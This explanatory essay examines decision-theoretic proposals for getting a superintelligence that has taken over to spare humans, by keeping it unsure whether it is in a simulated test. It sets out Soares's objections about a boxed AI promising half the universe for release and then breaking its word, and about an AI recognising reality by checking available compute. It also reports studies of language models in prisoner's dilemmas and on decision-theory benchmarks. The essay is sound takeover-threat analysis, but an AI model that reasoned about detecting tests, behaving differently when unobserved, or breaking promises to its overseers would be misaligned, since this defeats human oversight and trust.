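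Unpredictability is more useful against the blackmailer with the virus, who acts only when he is quite sure of being paid. If the agent can keep him unsure, he will not blackmail it, even if it would have paid. In the dispute over $100, unpredictability hurts an agent that has committed itself to fighting, because its rival will back down only if it can tell that the agent would fight.

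## A powerful AI that may be under test by weaker minds

Omega can do what it likes with the agent it predicts. Some writers on AI have asked about the opposite case, in which an AI with that much power over people might spare them because somebody could be testing it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, makes an unusually bold version of this argument. It claims that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) has a reason to devote a tiny share of its resources to the weak, because it can't rule out that it is in a simulation set up to see how it treats them.

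### How a karma test would work

The testers would be people in the far future, helped by a friendly superintelligence. They would simulate a world whose most powerful inhabitants believe that nobody can challenge them. In the post's example, these are old ladies who have mastered magic. Whenever the ladies try to work out how the universe works, the testers edit their thoughts so that they seem to find a proof that magic should exist. If one of the ladies notices a contradiction, the testers rewind her thinking and try again.

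The old ladies then decide how to treat the poor and weak. After a few years the testers reveal themselves. They give anyone who showed a little mercy control of far more resources in the real world, to use for whatever she wants, while the rest become ordinary citizens, with no reward or punishment. The testers avoid harsh punishments because they might be under test themselves.

In the post, the testers tamper with mathematics because an AI that has taken over might prove that it was always going to win. It might prove, for example, that building a superintelligence that shares human values is so hard that people fail everywhere, which would leave no successful humans to run simulations. Like the agent that found Omega's digit of pi to be even, an AI that had proved this would need grounds to doubt its own reasoning.

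According to the post, the chance of being in a karma test would justify using 0.0000001% of the universe, or one part in a billion, to be kind to humans. That would be ten trillion of the 10²² stars the post counts as within Earth's reach.

The post doesn't derive this figure. Suppose the AI wants as many resources as possible and values the reward as much as its whole universe. Giving up a billionth is worthwhile if its credence in being tested is above about one in a billion. If the reward is worth only a thousandth as much, the credence has to be above about one in a million. The post suggests that the reward could be vastly larger than anything the AI could otherwise obtain, in which case almost any credence would do. The share is small because the testers ask for little, not because a test is unlikely, and the same reasoning would tell the AI to give up nearly everything if it thought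 the testers wanted that.

### One planet for ten

An earlier proposal doesn't require tampering with mathematics. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) suggests that if people build a superintelligence that shares their values, they should use some of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building a superintelligence. If an AI takes over a simulated society but leaves people alive and free on Earth, and rewrites itself so that it can never harm them, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, it gets at most a server to run on.

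A real AI that spares Earth gives up one planet, and a simulated one gains ten. If the AI's credence that it is simulated is x, sparing Earth is worthwhile when 10x > 1 − x, so x must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

People can make up for a poor chance of success by running more simulations. Suppose they succeed with probability h and then run N simulations, and that if they fail, one real AI takes over. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should have a policy of sparing Earth when

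h × 10N > 1 − h.

If h is 1%, ten simulations are enough, and they cost the successful humans 100 planets.

The AI has to rewrite itself early because it may later become clever enough to be sure that it is real. It would then be like an agent that has heard "tails", since by sparing Earth it would give up a planet and get nothing in return. If it commits to sparing Earth while it is still unsure, it keeps the commitment after learning whether it is real. Even a CDT agent can have a reason to do this, since committing brings it the ten planets if it is simulated.

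Leaving people alive may lose the AI more than a planet, however, because it could slow the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million. That upper limit is ten times the share that the AI would give up under the karma-test proposal. He suggests that the simulators give an AI more if it cares about such delays.

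### What if the AI knows it is real?

In the argument so far, the AI spares people because it may be the one being tested. An AI that is sure it is real could still consider whether a policy of kindness would have earned a reward for a tested AI like itself. That case is much closer to the counterfactual mugging, and fewer decision theories support sparing people in it.

| What the AI believes | CDT | EDT | FDT or updateless |
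|---|---|---|---|
| It may be in a test | Can have a reason to be kind | Can have a reason to be kind | Can have a reason to be kind |
| It is real, but tests take place elsewhere in reality | No reason | A reason if its choice is good evidence of what tested AIs do | Can have a reason |
| It is real, and tests would take place only if mathematics were different | No reason | No reason | A reason only if it is updateless about mathematics too |

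The middle row applies to Matolcsi's proposal if the many-worlds interpretation is right and people succeed in some branches. Nesov excluded this possibility from the original mugging. If the rewards exist somewhere, an EDT agent that cares about planets in every branch can treat its own kindness as good news about those planets. But its kindness may be weak evidence, because the tested AIs don't know whether they are real. They could all be kind out of caution even if an AI that knows it is real would not be.

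The last row covers karma tests in which the AI trusts its proof that people could never have won. The AI then needs the updatelessness about mathematics that Demski came to doubt. *Karma Tests* concedes that nobody knows for certain whether an agent has a reason to pay in the mathematical version of the mugging. It claims that most updateless agents would do better by being kind, provided there is a limit to how much they can value any outcome.

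The proposal is attractive because it could insure both sides against losing everywhere. When a successful civilisation gives up planets to get an AI in another branch to spare some people, more people could have lived on those planets, so the trade is a loss for someone who only wants as many happy people as possible across all branches. But if mathematics determines whether people or AIs win, one side might win in every branch. Before knowing which, each side could prefer a guaranteed small share to the risk of getting nothing.

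Scott Alexander had earlier applied the mugging to unequal powers in an April Fools' Day post on Slate Star Codex. He imagined superintelligences in different universes agreeing to pursue a mixture of their goals. The strong ones might give the goals of the weak more weight than their strength alone would earn, so that they would do better if they were the weak ones. He also imagined a poor man telling a rich man that God had decided which of them would be rich, and that if he had been the rich one, he would have given to anyone who would have done the same for him. Alexander admitted that this skips over whether the poor man can predict the rich man, and whether the poor man made his decision before he knew he was poor.

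### Can people make a reward depend on what the AI does?

Nate Soares, co-author of the main paper on FDT, thinks decision theory gives people very little protection from a hostile superintelligence. An agent that follows FDT isn't kind to others just because they might have been kind to it. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, it takes both boxes if the predictor fills the opaque one whatever the agent does.

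Soares applies this to people who have an AI locked in a box and will release it if it promises them half the universe. They can't understand its mind well enough to tell whether it will keep its word once it is far more capable than they are. They may guess a 50% chance that it will, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is better than they could get from the next AI. But then they would also release any treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Their decision doesn't depend on what the AI will do, so the AI has no reason to pay them.

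A bargain works only if people's decision to release an AI depends enough on whether it would keep its promise. Suppose the AI promises to give up half the universe, and people release it with probability p if it would keep that promise and q if it would break it. An honest AI expects to keep p/2 of the universe and a treacherous one expects to keep q, so honesty is the better policy only if p is more than twice q. If the AI promises a billionth of the universe instead, p needs to exceed q by only about one part in a billion, which makes small requests much easier to defend.

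Soares doesn't think that small requests are safe either, even a request for a single star system, which is roughly a 10⁻²⁴ share of the reachable universe. He expects a superintelligence to be able to establish that the chance that people's decision depended on its own is even smaller than that. For example, it could study how people had inspected it and see that they had looked in the wrong place.

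This objection is strong against bargains made before an AI's release, but weaker against tests. Testers can watch what a simulated AI does and reward it afterwards, so they don't have to forecast whether it will be kind. Matolcsi proposes that friendly superintelligences check that the AI has bound itself and its successors. By then the testers would no longer be the weaker side. The people a real AI might spare are weak, but they would have to resemble the people who, in more fortunate circumstances, became strong enough to run the test.

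Soares also expects an AI to recognise the real world when it reaches it, because the real world has far more computing power than any simulation people could build, and the AI could check this by solving problems that need it. Matolcsi accepts this about present-day simulations but not about those a civilisation spanning galaxies could run. A reader of the karma-test post similarly doubted that people would understand a superintelligence well enough to deceive every part of its mind. The post's author replied that the test subjects could be of human intelligence or lower, as long as they believed they were the most powerful beings in their world. This makes the tests easier to run but gives a superintelligence less reason to think it is in one, because it would have to suspect that the testers could also deceive minds as capable as its own.

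In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares raises a different problem, which is that people might not succeed in 20% of the branches of reality even if we estimate their chance of success at 20%. Success could require 75 separate coincidences, each with even odds. People would then succeed in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 3.8 × 10²². Even if the people who succeeded traded away every star within reach, they would struggle to get a single star for those who failed. Matolcsi answers that an AI should consider every civilisation roughly like ours, including those that diverged from it 200 years ago, and not only the branches starting from today. His proposal can't help if people fail in all of those too, which is the case karma tests are meant for.

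### Who else might be testing?

Suppose the AI does think it may be in a simulation. Soares asks why the simulators would reward it for kindness to people rather than for pursuing its own goals efficiently or filling the universe with corkscrews. Simulators who rewarded one of those other things would resemble No-mega.

If one possible tester would reward kindness and another would give an equal reward for ruthlessness, the AI's choice depends on the difference between their probabilities. Let k be the AI's credence in the first kind of tester and r its credence in the second. If either reward is worth as much as the AI's universe, using a billionth of that universe for people is worthwhile only when k − r is above about one in a billion. If the AI can't rule out a karma test, then k is above zero, but the argument also needs a reason to think that k is larger than r.

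Matolcsi thinks a simulated AI should expect friendly simulators with a probability at least as high as the probability that people win. He argues that a civilisation's descendants would be particularly interested in the moment when it was about to build a superintelligence, and that if people won, those descendants would probably be friendly to people. He also says he published the proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that people like us intend to carry it out. A reader of the karma-test post thought such declarations would be poor evidence if people made them only to influence an AI.

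Matolcsi's reason is less useful for karma tests, as he said in the comments on that post. An AI that suspects its testers of corrupting its logic can't rely on much else it believes about them. They might want it to protect every rock, or to create new beings instead of sparing existing ones. The post's author suggested being kind to all weaker agents, since there are enough stars for everyone. Matolcsi replied that there isn't enough room if "agent" and "existing" can mean almost anything. The author also thought that beings who enjoyed torture would be rare, because evolution tends to produce similar creatures. Matolcsi answered that beings in a world with different mathematics might not have evolved at all.

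The author then proposed a more limited test, in which the testers change only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to win, and reward the AI for sharing with humans in particular. This is similar to Nesov's suggestion that Omega should alter only the step that checks the digit of pi. Everything else the AI knows about people would still be true, so it could reasonably guess what they wanted. But the test requires that the altered fact have few connections with the rest of the AI's knowledge, and the difficulty of giving an AI human values is probably connected with much of what the AI knows about minds. Matolcsi agrees that such trades are worth attempting eventually. He would start with nearby branches, where each side can understand the other, and thinks there is a decent chance that trades across different mathematics won't work at all.

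### How present-day language models respond

These arguments assume an AI that acts on its beliefs about agents like itself. Some language models already do this in simple games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after reading a score for how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers collected ten answers for each decision. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

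| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose |

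The models' written reasoning suggests that the ones that cooperated did so mainly for their own benefit. As the score rose, they increasingly argued that the other player would probably choose as they did, which is how an EDT agent reasons. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, as a CDT agent would. Kundu and colleagues also tested some of the models in four other games and found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players.

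Some models gave the score too much weight. In a further experiment, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing the players' answers on a test. Two of the tests used were just random coin tosses or die rolls, so the score was no evidence of how the other player would choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time respectively when the score was 100%. The models cooperated without evidence that the other player's choice depended on theirs, which is the mistake Soares warns people against when they bargain with an AI.

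Cooperating in these games doesn't show that a model would pay Omega. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model doesn't know what the other player has chosen, and it collects its own winnings. An EDT agent can therefore cooperate with a similar player and still refuse Omega. In the experiment, neither player had power over the other, and nothing suggested that the game might be a test of kindness.

More general tests have the same limitation. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* informally tested seven leading models on Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All of them took one box and gave the thirder's answer. With the million dollars reduced to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. At those stakes, taking one box has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, so the switch could reflect doubts about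 the predictor rather than a change of decision theory.

DTBench, a larger test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Epoch AI, which publishes DTBench results, says that 407 have objectively correct answers and the other 130 measure which theory's advice a model prefers. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour EDT more. But EDT, FDT and updateless theories often give the same advice. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Of the 17 that didn't also test something else, only two clearly distinguished ordinary EDT from its updateless version.

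No published study seems to report how models from 2025 or 2026 answer the counterfactual mugging. An informative test would be to tell a model that the coin landed tails, then vary whether Omega predicts by running a copy of the model or by studying a record of it. A model that paid only when Omega ran copies would be reasoning like a CDT or EDT agent that thinks it may be one of those copies. Paying in both versions would be better evidence of updateless choice, provided the model believed what it was told about the coin.
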